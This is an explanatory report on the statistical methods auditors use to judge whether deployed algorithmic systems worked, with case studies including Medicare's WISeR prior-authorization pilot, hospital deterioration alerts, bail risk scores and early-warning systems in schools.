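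Publishing only the studies that pass the test can make the problem worse, because some pass when chance hides a real trend. Even a trend that was truly flat before the launch can change at the launch, for example if a new manager arrives and buys the system in the same month.

Medical research still depends heavily on these tests. Feng and colleagues reviewed 42 difference-in-differences papers published in three leading medical journals between 2022 and 2024, and found that 28 used a traditional test of earlier trends. None calculated the test's power or estimated how much a violation of the assumptions could change the result.

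### How large a violation would overturn the result

A method that Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published in 2023 replaces the pass-or-fail test with a range. Let δ be the difference between the groups, relative to the last period before the launch, that would exist without the system. Each event-study coefficient is the true effect plus δ. Before the launch the true effect is zero, so the coefficients show δ directly. Afterwards δ is hidden, and the auditor limits how fast it can change:

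$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\;\le\;\bar M\times\text{(largest change between adjacent periods before the launch)}$$

Setting M̄ to 1 means assuming that the groups drift apart no faster in any month after the launch than in the worst month before it. Suppose the worst earlier change was 0.2 points and the estimated effect in the first month is −0.6. Ignoring sampling error, the true effect then lies between −0.8 and −0.4. The range reaches zero when M̄ is 3, the breakdown value. Long-run effects are harder to defend than immediate ones because drift can accumulate. By the third month it can reach three times the one-month limit, so the same estimate of −0.6 has a breakdown value of 1.

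If the groups were drifting apart steadily, it makes more sense for the auditor to extend the earlier trend in a straight line and allow departures from that line only up to a set amount. In the example of the 0.2-point monthly drift, a straight line would account for the whole 1-point benefit.

Few published results hold up when much drift is allowed for. Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, reanalyzed 49 political science studies. Switching from the standard regression to imputation never changed the sign of a main estimate, though the number of statistically insignificant results rose from one to twelve. The researchers could apply a version of Rambachan and Roth's method to 42 of the studies. With M̄ at only 0.5, just eight could still rule out an effect of zero. The other 34 may still be right, but most had too little data to distinguish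 a real effect from a modest drift, a more common weakness in this sample than negative weights. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similarly fragile result, with a breakdown value of 0.30 for the effect of AI search on daily comments in online discussions.

A high breakdown value can also mislead. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a case in which an estimate that pooled all the adoption groups held up under parallel-trends violations larger than the entire visible pre-adoption trend. Pooling had hidden that some groups were already on a different path before adoption. Without those groups, the estimated effect was close to zero. An auditor should therefore plot pre-adoption trends separately for each group of adopters. If staff may have reacted before the launch, the pre-launch coefficients may reflect that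 reaction as well as drift. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows how to vary the assumptions about anticipation and parallel trends together.

### Who gets the system first

Knowing how managers chose the order of a rollout is often more useful than another statistical test. Chiu and colleagues argue that the parallel trends assumption is credible only if the timing of adoption is unrelated to how outcomes would have changed without the system.

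Managers often start with the sites that have the worst results. This doesn't bias the comparison if those sites have always been worse by about the same amount, but it does if managers are reacting to a recent bad spell. Suppose two hospitals normally have an event rate of 10%, and one of them gets the alert after quarterly rates of 10, 10, 10 and 12%. Its rate then returns to 10%, as it would have done without the alert. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses the last quarter before adoption as its baseline, so it estimates that the alert reduced the rate by 2 points. Imputation uses the average of all four earlier quarters, 10.5%, so it estimates a reduction of half a point. An event-study plot would reveal the problem, because the points from before the bad quarter would be as low as the points after the launch.

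The bias is in the opposite direction if the hospital is in lasting decline. The hospital's event rate would have kept rising without the alert, so the alert looks less helpful than it is, or even harmful.

Starting with willing sites tends to make the system look more effective than it is. A hospital that volunteers may have an energetic manager who is also improving staffing and training. If its event rate was already falling by 0.3 points more per quarter than the rate at other hospitals, a useless alert would appear to have cut the rate by 1.2 points after a year. Earlier data would reveal this trend if the improvements began long before the alert, but not if they began at the same time. Even when trends are parallel, the estimate applies only to the volunteers, and hospitals that didn't want the alert may benefit less because their staff ignore it.

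Managers may also postpone the launch at a site that is short-staffed or in crisis. The comparison group then contains the sites whose results are getting worse, which again makes the system look good. Launching at each site when its old software contract expires is much safer, provided the organization signed those contracts long before anyone planned the rollout. A lottery would be safer still. The auditor should ask for the original schedule as well as the actual launch dates, because a site whose date changed probably moved for a reason.

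## What rollouts of deployed systems have shown

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began requiring advance approval, known as prior authorization, for certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private insurers often require it, but traditional Medicare had rarely done so. In this pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), Medicare hires technology companies to review the requests and encourages them to use AI. Doctors elsewhere kept working under the old rules, so researchers can compare changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country.

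### Fewer treatments under WISeR

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first estimates in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database with records of more than 300 million patients. They compared monthly use of the targeted services in the six states with use in all other states and Washington, D.C., over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The raw changes in the table come from a physician's newsletter, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

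| Services | Raw change, pilot states | Raw change, elsewhere | Estimated effect | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | about −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | No significant change | | |

All six states started the pilot on the same day and no comparison state had it, so the negative weights that can distort estimates from staggered rollouts don't arise here.

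The services in the last row serve as a placebo test. If something other than the approval requirement had reduced treatment in the six states, use of these services should have fallen too. The test supports the study's conclusion only weakly, because the procedures are so rare that it could easily miss a real change. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, names two services that Medicare postponed, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, which together made up less than 1% of spending on the services KFF analyzed.

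The raw figures for the never-included services also show a relative fall of about 7% (0.98 divided by 1.05). If this fall reflected a real drift that also affected injections, the effect on injections would be about 9% instead of 15%, and most of the second-quarter effect would disappear. The fall is more likely due to chance, because the drop in injections began at the launch and then faded, whereas a steady drift would have grown.

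Levin-Scherz's newsletter describes the six states as having chronically high rates of these procedures, which would matter if Medicare had chosen them after a temporary spike. But KFF's figures for 2024 show that the six states had 19.3% of traditional Medicare's members and 19.7% of the people who used the targeted services, so their overall rate was about average. Rates in individual states ranged from 24 users per 1,000 members in Washington to 43 in Arizona, compared with 32 nationally. Medicare's selection criteria included service volume and how easily each state could be compared with others under the same regional claims contractor.

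The newsletter also states that the data were not limited to Medicare enrollees. The University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says the patients were in traditional Medicare, and its account is closer to the source. If the data did include privately insured patients, whom the pilot doesn't cover, the fall among Medicare patients would probably be larger than the published estimate.

A second policy change complicates the figure for the other services. On the day WISeR began, Medicare also cut what it pays for skin substitutes, which treat chronic wounds, from an average of $1,470 per square centimeter in 2024 to about $127 for most uses. The cut applied nationwide, but in 2024 Medicare had spent $143 per member on these products in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma. The cut could therefore change their use by different amounts in different states, and the estimate of WISeR's effect would include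 that difference. The estimate for injections doesn't have this problem.

### Delay, denial and the role of AI

Some of the missing treatments may only have been late. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2026) reported that approvals at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average, and that almost 100 patients there were waiting for injections. If every patient in a state still got an injection, but 19 days later than before, the number of injections would fall by 21% in the first quarter, because 19 of its 90 days would have none. The number would return to normal in the second quarter, because patients delayed from the first quarter would replace those delayed into the third.

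A delay of that length could explain the whole first-quarter fall in injections, but not the 9% fall in the second quarter unless waits were still getting longer. The 18% second-quarter fall in other services is even harder to explain by delay. Doctors may also have given some treatments early, in December, because Medicare had announced the pilot the previous July. That would violate the no-anticipation assumption and exaggerate the initial drop.

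*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the companies' problems at the launch, citing letters from Medicare's administrators that came out through a public-records lawsuit. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, some of them 23 days old, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Ohio's contractor missed two deadlines for opening its online portal.

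The study estimates the combined effect of these problems, the approval requirement, the AI tools, a rule that a human clinician must review every denial, and the companies' financial incentive to refuse requests. The companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. An approval requirement with human reviewers and paper forms might have reduced treatment just as much, because some doctors will stop proposing a procedure if each request takes an hour of work.

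To isolate the AI's effect, Medicare would need other states with the same requirement and payment scheme but no AI. Comparing the six pilot states with one another wouldn't be enough, because each has its own contractor and the effects of the contractors' software couldn't be separated from other differences between the states.

The estimates don't show whether patients lost care they needed. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash calls this the key question that the researchers can't yet answer. Levin-Scherz describes the services as low-value, but concedes that some patients might benefit from them. Answering the question would require data on outcomes for patients who went without, such as pain, mobility and whether they later needed surgery. Some may have been treated across a state line. KFF Health News'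 *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* mentions an Oklahoma farmer who was considering treatment in Kansas to avoid the approval process. If many patients did this, the comparison would overstate how much care they lost, because their treatments would also raise the figures for the comparison states.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), by the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, examined who lost out in an earlier rollout, Indiana's attempt to automate welfare applications. From October 2007, the state and its main contractor, IBM, replaced local caseworkers with call centers, online forms and centralized document processing in 59 of 92 counties. The other 33 counties kept their caseworkers and served as the comparison group. The system did not use machine learning, so the study is evidence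 about automating an office's procedures, not about the quality of a model's predictions.

One year after automation, enrollment was down 15% in SNAP (food assistance), 24% in TANF (cash assistance for poor families), and 4% in Medicaid (health insurance). Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between programs to recertification, in which recipients prove that they still qualify. Documents are more likely to go missing when a program requires more work at that stage.

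The people who lost benefits at recertification were needier than average, while the people whom the system kept from enrolling were less needy. An auditor who looked only at the average need of everyone enrolled could miss both changes. If 100 very poor families lose their food assistance and 100 better-off families never get in, the average need of the remaining families may hardly change. The WISeR estimates are also averages, so a 15% fall in injections could come mostly from patients who would have gained little or from patients in severe pain who couldn't manage the process.

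The comparison counties were essential because the rollout overlapped with a recession, when more families needed help. If enrollment would have grown by 12% without automation, and automation reduced it by 15%, a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of only about 5% (1.12 × 0.85 = 0.95).

Indiana canceled the contract in 2009, but much of the fall in Medicaid enrollment persisted. Evaluating a system by switching it off can therefore miss the harm it did, because enrollment barely changes if people don't return when the old procedure is restored.

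### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alerts

Hospitals have evaluated alerts for patient deterioration both with and without comparison groups. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, introduced alerts at 19 hospitals on different dates between 2016 and 2019. Remote nurses reviewed the records of patients a model scored as high-risk and contacted the hospital's rapid response team if they were concerned.

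*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient triggered a live alert with 28,462 in which the patient's score reached the same level but the alerts weren't yet running. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the alerts (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

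Comparing only patients who reached the threshold avoids the selection bias in comparing alerted with unalerted patients. Patients first reach the threshold before an alert can change their care, so this comparison also avoids a problem in the Stanford study, which classified patients by their highest score. The comparison could still be biased if nurses started taking vital signs more often after the launch, because the software would then catch brief, harmless spikes that it had previously missed. Healthier patients would enter the alerted group and lower its death rate even if the alerts saved no lives.

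The staggered dates help separate the effect of the alerts from general improvements in hospital care, but not from the other changes that came with the alerts. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that Kaiser also substantially increased the staffing of its rapid response teams. The Kaiser study is good evidence that the alerts and accompanying changes together reduced deaths in the late 2010s, but much weaker evidence that another hospital would get the same benefit by installing only the software.

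### Before-and-after studies

Without comparison hospitals, an evaluator can only compare outcomes before and after the launch. That difference has two parts:

$$E[Y_2-Y_1\mid D=1]=\text{effect of the system}+E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid D=1]$$

The last term is the change that would have happened without the system. Difference-in-differences estimates this change from other sites, while a before-and-after study assumes that it is zero or that adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics removes it.

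Deaths among high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout of the Epic Deterioration Index. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* describes 23,132 high-risk patients and mentions no comparison group, so the study seems to have only compared patients before and after the rollout. The raw percentages imply a 24% fall in the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors), but after adjustment for patients' risk the fall was 18%. Differences in recorded risk therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Unrecorded differences could account for more of it, as could any general improvement in the hospitals' care over the same period.

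The researchers credit the lower death rate to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to rapid response teams. The fall of 4.5 percentage points is large, and the program may well have caused some of it, but the figures can't show how much would have happened anyway.

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated a machine-learning warning system in the general medicine unit of a Canadian teaching hospital. They reported results both with and without a comparison group, which consisted of cardiology, respirology and nephrology units without alerts. The outcome was death in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care.

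| Comparison | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Control units, without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |
| Difference-in-differences | | | 0.79 (0.50 to 1.24) |

Adding the controls made a favorable result inconclusive, although the estimated reduction in risk only fell from 26% to 21%. The interval widened because the change in the control units is also uncertain, and the difference between two uncertain changes is less certain than either one. The before-and-after interval is narrower only because it leaves out uncertainty about the change that would have happened anyway.

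The controls therefore showed that the hospital had too few deaths to confirm the benefit, but they did not refute it. They may also be imperfect controls, because the alerts ran from November 2020 to June 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected general medicine more than cardiology or nephrology.

### A staggered rollout analyzed as a before-and-after study

Different start dates help in estimating a system's effect only if the analysis uses them. Kim and colleagues studied DeepCARS, an alert that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, at three South Korean hospitals without rapid response teams. They describe the rollout as staggered, and they analyzed 164,761 admissions from January 2022 to June 2025. After the launch, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% (4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital by 15% (10% to 21%).

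However, their main model doesn't adjust for calendar year. They explain that the period when some hospitals had the system and others didn't was brief, from 2023 to February 2024. The estimates therefore mostly compare earlier and later patients at the same hospitals. As a check, the researchers matched patients admitted to the same hospital in the same calendar year, and again found fewer deaths with the system (relative risk 0.71, interval 0.57 to 0.89). This rules out slow changes over several years as the explanation. But a hospital has patients both with and without the system only in its launch year, so the check is still a before-and-after comparison, over a shorter period and without other hospitals as controls.

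The shorter period might not help much at the third hospital, where almost all the time after the launch overlapped with a national healthcare crisis that began in 2024. Kim and colleagues argue that a single national event could hardly explain better outcomes at three hospitals with different launch dates. That is reasonable, but local changes may also have affected outcomes at each hospital, and three hospitals are too few for these to average out.

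The size of the effect is another reason to doubt it. Deaths fell by about 21 per 10,000 admissions, from about 126 to 105, but cardiac arrests fell by only 3, so preventing arrests can't explain most of the fall in deaths. About 132 in 10,000 admissions had an alert. If the system saved lives only through alerts, the death rate among these patients would have had to fall by about 16 percentage points. Staff could also see scores below the alert level and may have acted on them, but such a large effect is hard to believe from software that came with no added staff and no required response. Four of the study's nine authors work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS.

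### What comparison groups can hide

A comparison group doesn't isolate a system's effect if the groups were already changing differently. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a 2025 study of 94 US nursing homes whose electronic record system included an AI feature and 124 that used the same system without it. Over 11 quarters, 16 of 18 quality measures improved significantly more in the homes with AI. Only 11 of those met the study's test for parallel earlier trends. One of the 11, major falls, decreased by 9% (1% to 17%).

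The five failures make the other 11 results less convincing. They suggest that the homes with AI may have changed differently even without it, perhaps because better-managed homes were more likely to buy the feature.

The system may also affect the comparison group. The review describes an evaluation of software that moves urgent patient messages to the front of a nurse's queue. Compared with the change for low-scoring messages, the median time before a nurse read a high-scoring one fell by 9 minutes during business hours and 21 minutes at other times. But moving one message forward delays others. Suppose a nurse takes 3 minutes per message and the software moves an urgent message from tenth place to first. The urgent message is read 27 minutes sooner, and the nine messages it overtakes each wait 3 minutes longer. Using those nine as the comparison group makes the gain appear to be 30 minutes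 instead of 27. The error is small when few messages are urgent and grows with the share that the software moves.

### When everyone starts on the same day

A county that introduces a tool in all its courts at once has no local comparison group. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) studied a large Texas county that adopted a risk score for bail decisions. To address this problem, they treated the start date as a cutoff and compared defendants booked into jail just before it with those booked just after.

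This is a regression discontinuity with the date as the running variable. It improves on a before-and-after comparison because it can allow for gradual change. Suppose the share of defendants released without paying money is already rising by 1 percentage point a month, and the new tool raises it by 6 points. The average for the year after the launch will be 18 points higher than the average for the year before: 12 points from the existing trend, since the midpoints of the two years are 12 months apart, and 6 from the tool. Lines fitted separately to the two years will be 6 points apart at the launch date, which is the true effect.

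The Texas researchers found that adopting the score increased release on bonds that required no money and reduced detention before trial, mostly among poor defendants. They found no increase in violent reoffending before trial and only suggestive evidence of a small increase in nonviolent reoffending.

The design assumes that nothing else changed on the start date. This assumption is often harder to defend when the cutoff is a date than when it is a score, because organizations often start new policies, budgets and staff rotations on the same day. If a county launches a tool on January 1, an auditor can look for a similar jump on January 1 of other years. The auditor can also check whether the number of bookings or the mix of charges changed abruptly, in case the police changed their arrest practices.

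Waiting for more data helps less when the cutoff is a start date than when it is a score. Another year of patients at Stanford would have added more people with scores near 65, but another year of bookings in Texas would only add defendants booked further from the start date. The number of bookings in the weeks around that date is fixed, so an auditor who needs more cases has to widen the window and rely more on the fitted trends.

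The estimate also covers only the first days or weeks of use, before judges have learned when to trust the score, so it could be very misleading for a system with a difficult launch. A date cutoff applied to injections under WISeR would mainly have measured the disruption of January 2026 and missed how much of the initial fall had reversed by the second quarter.

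## Where these designs agree and disagree with randomized trials

Every design described so far relies on an assumption that researchers can't prove from the design's own data. In a within-study comparison, researchers test a design by estimating the same effect twice, first with a randomized trial and then with the design, without using the trial's control group. If the two estimates are close, the design's assumptions probably held in that case.

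### One job program, evaluated twice

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test in 1986, which Imbens and Xu (2024) describe and reanalyze in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. LaLonde used a randomized trial of National Supported Work, a US program that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. In the trial, training raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and tried to recover those figures with the regression methods of the time.

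Most of the estimates were far off, and many implied that training sharply reduced earnings. The survey groups were a poor match for the trainees. In 1975, before the training, the men in the two main surveys earned an average of about $14,000 and $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. Tests of how well each model fitted the data didn't reveal which estimates were closest to the truth.

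In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's result for a subset of the men by discarding survey respondents who didn't resemble the trainees. Imbens and Xu find that a range of modern methods give similar answers once the groups overlap. But placebo tests, which look for an effect of the training on earnings from before it began, generally find one in these data. So the groups seem to differ in ways the records don't capture, and the close match to the trial may be partly luck.

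### How large the gaps usually are

In *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021) pooled 39 within-study comparisons of studies that use a comparison group. They examined how much three features reduce bias: an earlier measurement of the outcome, a comparison group from the same area, and a fairly rich set of other recorded facts. They treated bias as tolerable if the estimate differed from the trial's by less than 0.10 standard deviations. The table gives their more cautious estimates.

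| Features of the study | Average gap (standard deviations) | Spread of the gaps (standard deviations) | Chance of a tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.10 | 0.31 | 26% |
| Earlier outcome only | −0.03 | 0.14 | 55% |
| Earlier outcome and local comparison group | 0.00 | 0.11 | 64% |
| All three | −0.01 | 0.10 | 69% |

A less cautious model gives 99% for the last figure. The two models differ mainly in how much variation they predict among future studies, and 39 studies, most of them about school achievement, can't show which prediction is right.

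Cutoff designs have matched trials more closely. *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 15 within-study comparisons, each of which estimated the effect at the cutoff with both a trial and a cutoff design. The average gap between the two estimates was less than 0.01 standard deviations. After a statistical adjustment that pulls each study's gap toward those of the others, every gap was within 0.07 standard deviations.

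These results show that the method does not generally overestimate or underestimate effects. Any single study could still be far off, because large errors in opposite directions can average to zero. The adjusted figures are most relevant to someone who can interpret a new result alongside many similar studies, but an auditor usually has only one study. The unadjusted gaps varied more, especially in samples of fewer than about 1,100 and in studies that assumed a particular shape for the relationship between score and outcome. Chaplin also suspects that researchers are less likely to choose a bandwidth that suits their expectations when their results will be checked against a trial.

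Gelman (2018), in a post titled *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design*, accepts the review as good news but argues that it shows the method working in well-chosen settings. The review provides little evidence about settings where the assumptions are doubtful, such as when an alert's effects change the score used to define the cutoff.

Even a tolerable gap can be too large for an audit. If 10% of patients have a serious event, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a gap of 0.10 standard deviations is 3 percentage points. An alert that cuts the rate from 10% to 9% has an effect only a third as large.

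Each comparison below pairs a trial with an observational study of a different system or different people. Because these are not within-study comparisons, a disagreement doesn't show that either study is wrong.

### Early warnings in schools

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. School teams using the system look for warning signs to find students at risk, then assign them help and monitor their progress. A lottery assigned 37 schools to start in the 2014–15 school year and 36 to wait a year. The trial followed 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

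| Outcome after one year | Schools with the system | Schools without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of class time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

This trial found small falls of equal size in chronic absence and course failure, although Perdomo and colleagues summarize it as affecting only absence. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), which developed the system and ran the trial, overstated these results in its headline, *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation*. The share of students short of credits was the same in both groups, and nobody has shown that reducing absence or course failure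 in this way raises graduation. However, the trial may understate what the system could do, because most schools carried out little of its seven-step process.

The Wisconsin study and the trial measured different effects in different people, so the imprecise Wisconsin estimate, a 4.8-point rise in graduation, doesn't contradict the trial. The trial compared entire schools with and without a program after one year. The Wisconsin study compared two labels for students at a single score and followed them to graduation. The trial's program could have helped even if the Wisconsin label had no effect, or the reverse.

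Yusuf Canbolat's cutoff study is a closer match to the trial because both measured absence, though in different students. According to Education Week (2024), the warning system in Canbolat's study improved attendance only for high-income students. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a university policy brief on the study, concludes that such a system may not be enough to reach disadvantaged students. The trial's average effect could also come only from high-income students.

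A second trial, *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019), covered 41 high schools and gave each participating school a half-time staff member to run the program. It found no effect on the outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, though chronic absence, a secondary outcome, fell.

Washington State's policy research institute, WSIPP, combined both trials with Canbolat's study. WSIPP's *Early warning systems for attendance*, whose literature review dates from March 2026, reports four effect estimates, none significant at the 5% level. It estimates benefits of $64 per student and costs of $162. These figures are a useful warning against assuming that the systems pay for themselves, but the analysis averages effects on whole schools with an effect at a cutoff, and no single program has that average effect.

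Randomized studies sometimes find larger benefits than non-randomized ones. In a review of attendance programs summarized by the HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon, the randomized studies found larger reductions in chronic absence. The review covers 49 studies, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The difference may come from the programs rather than the methods, because researchers may run trials on the more promising programs.

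### Bail decisions in Dane County and Kentucky

The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score their risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula combines the scores with other information and recommends either a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even.

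In the first 12 months of the trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges gave signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% of cases with it. The published counts imply a difference of −0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 3.5. In Kentucky, by contrast, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 to 16 points after the 2011 law.

But the average hides changes in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report how often judges agreed with the formula. Their counts give these results:

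| Formula's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% | +3.4 (−0.4 to 7.2) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% | +8.3 (0.8 to 15.8) |

Judges moved toward the recommendation in both groups, though the first change could be due to chance. The changes nearly canceled out because one made decisions more lenient and the other made them harsher. The recommendations also differed from those in Kentucky. Dane County's formula was harsher than its judges, recommending cash bail in 36% of the cases without a printout, while judges imposed it in 25%. Kentucky recommended leniency in 90% of cases, much more often than its judges had granted it.

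Kentucky also had more decisions that could change. Before the law, 69% of its low- and moderate-risk cases did not get lenient bail, and the law changed the decision in about 22% of those. In Dane County, judges without the printout departed from 15% of the formula's signature-bond recommendations. The 3.4-point rise equals 23% of those cases, with an interval from below zero to 48%. The two estimates are almost the same by this measure, but Dane County's is too imprecise to confirm that the effects are similar.

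The studies still measure different effects in different people. Officials in Dane County could ignore the score, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the law's recommendation, and the law may also have protected them from blame. The trial measured the effect of a printout in one case, in a court that was already using the tool in others. If judges learned from the printouts and applied the lesson to cases without one, the trial would understate the effect of adopting the tool. Imai and colleagues found evidence against one case affecting decisions in the next, but a slow change in judges' general approach would be harder to detect.

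### Whether the judges made better decisions

A change in decisions may or may not be an improvement. Suppose a decision is wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or requires cash bail from someone who would have appeared anyway. Nobody observes the second kind of error, which is the selective labels problem again. Let D be 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond, and let Y* be 1 if the person would miss court after a signature bond. The error rate is

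$$P(D=0,Y^*=1)+P(D=1,Y^*=0)=P(D=0,Y^*=1)-P(D=0,Y^*=0)+P(Y^*=0)$$

The first two terms on the right involve only people who got signature bonds, so the researchers can calculate them from the records. The last term, the share of all arrested people who would appear in court, is unknown. Random assignment makes it the same on average with and without the printout, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore measure the change in errors without knowing the error rate itself. This requires that the printout affect people's behavior only through the judge's decision.

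Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change. The published counts imply that the printout raised the error rate by 0.8 percentage points for missed court dates (−6.6 to 8.1) and lowered it by 1.7 points for new crimes (−9.0 to 5.5). These intervals include both a useful improvement and a serious deterioration, so the trial gives no evidence that the printout helped but doesn't show that it was useless. Following the formula automatically would have been significantly worse than leaving decisions to the judge, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

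### Child protection scores

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a field experiment with a score for reports of child abuse. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, access to the score made intervention more accurate, reduced injuries reported by hospitals, and narrowed racial and economic gaps in intervention rates. In an observational study of the Allegheny County tool, Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan also found smaller gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate, cases opened and removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the development of that tool.

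The studies agree about the direction of the effect on racial gaps, but they cover different places and tools. An office can also narrow the gap in different ways. One that investigates 50% of reports about Black children and 40% of reports about white children could halve the gap by investigating fewer Black families or more white ones. These changes would have very different consequences for families and for children's safety, so the trial's injury result is especially valuable. Hospital records are also a better measure of harm than new reports of abuse, because families under investigation have more contact with people who might report them.

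Other observational studies found less favorable results. Haim and Vaithianathan cite one in which scores increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state but reduced disparities in others. Another, covering 121 counties, found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, narrower racial gaps, and possibly more intervention in poor families. Both studies examined tools that staff use after deciding to investigate, so they don't contradict the trial, which tested a score used to make that decision.

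### Hospital alerts

Trials of hospital alerts have had mixed results. In an early trial, published in 2013, Bailey and colleagues sent real-time deterioration alerts to nurses on some general wards and withheld them on others. They correctly identified high-risk patients, but outcomes were no better on the wards that received the alerts. Two recent trials had much more favorable results.

In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested a model called CONCERN on 74 hospital units with about 60,900 patient stays. The model uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping that often show a nurse is worried, such as extra checks of vital signs. The risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in units with the system (22% to 47%), while the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher (9% to 43%).

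Stanford's main measure would have counted those extra transfers, like the extra team calls at RWJBarnabas, as bad outcomes, even though deaths fell. The trial is therefore another reason to judge these systems by deaths instead of by how often staff escalate care. It doesn't refute Stanford's estimate that escalations fell by 10.4 points, because the models, the responses and the patients were all different.

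In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues tested a simple rule-based sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. They staggered the rollout but randomized the order in which wards started, instead of letting managers choose it. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with screening (7% to 23%). Kaiser Permanente's rollout study found a 16% reduction in deaths within 30 days. The similar figures are encouraging but don't validate Kaiser's method, since the alerts, staffing and patients differed.

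### A trial whose control group changed

Randomization makes the groups in a trial comparable, but it can't guarantee that the control group gets the system people care about. In the months around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. The control group kept Facebook's standard feed, which an algorithm ranks. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that the newest-first feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources and had no detectable effect on political polarization.

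During the experiment, Meta made emergency changes to the standard algorithm to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group. Readers could then wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

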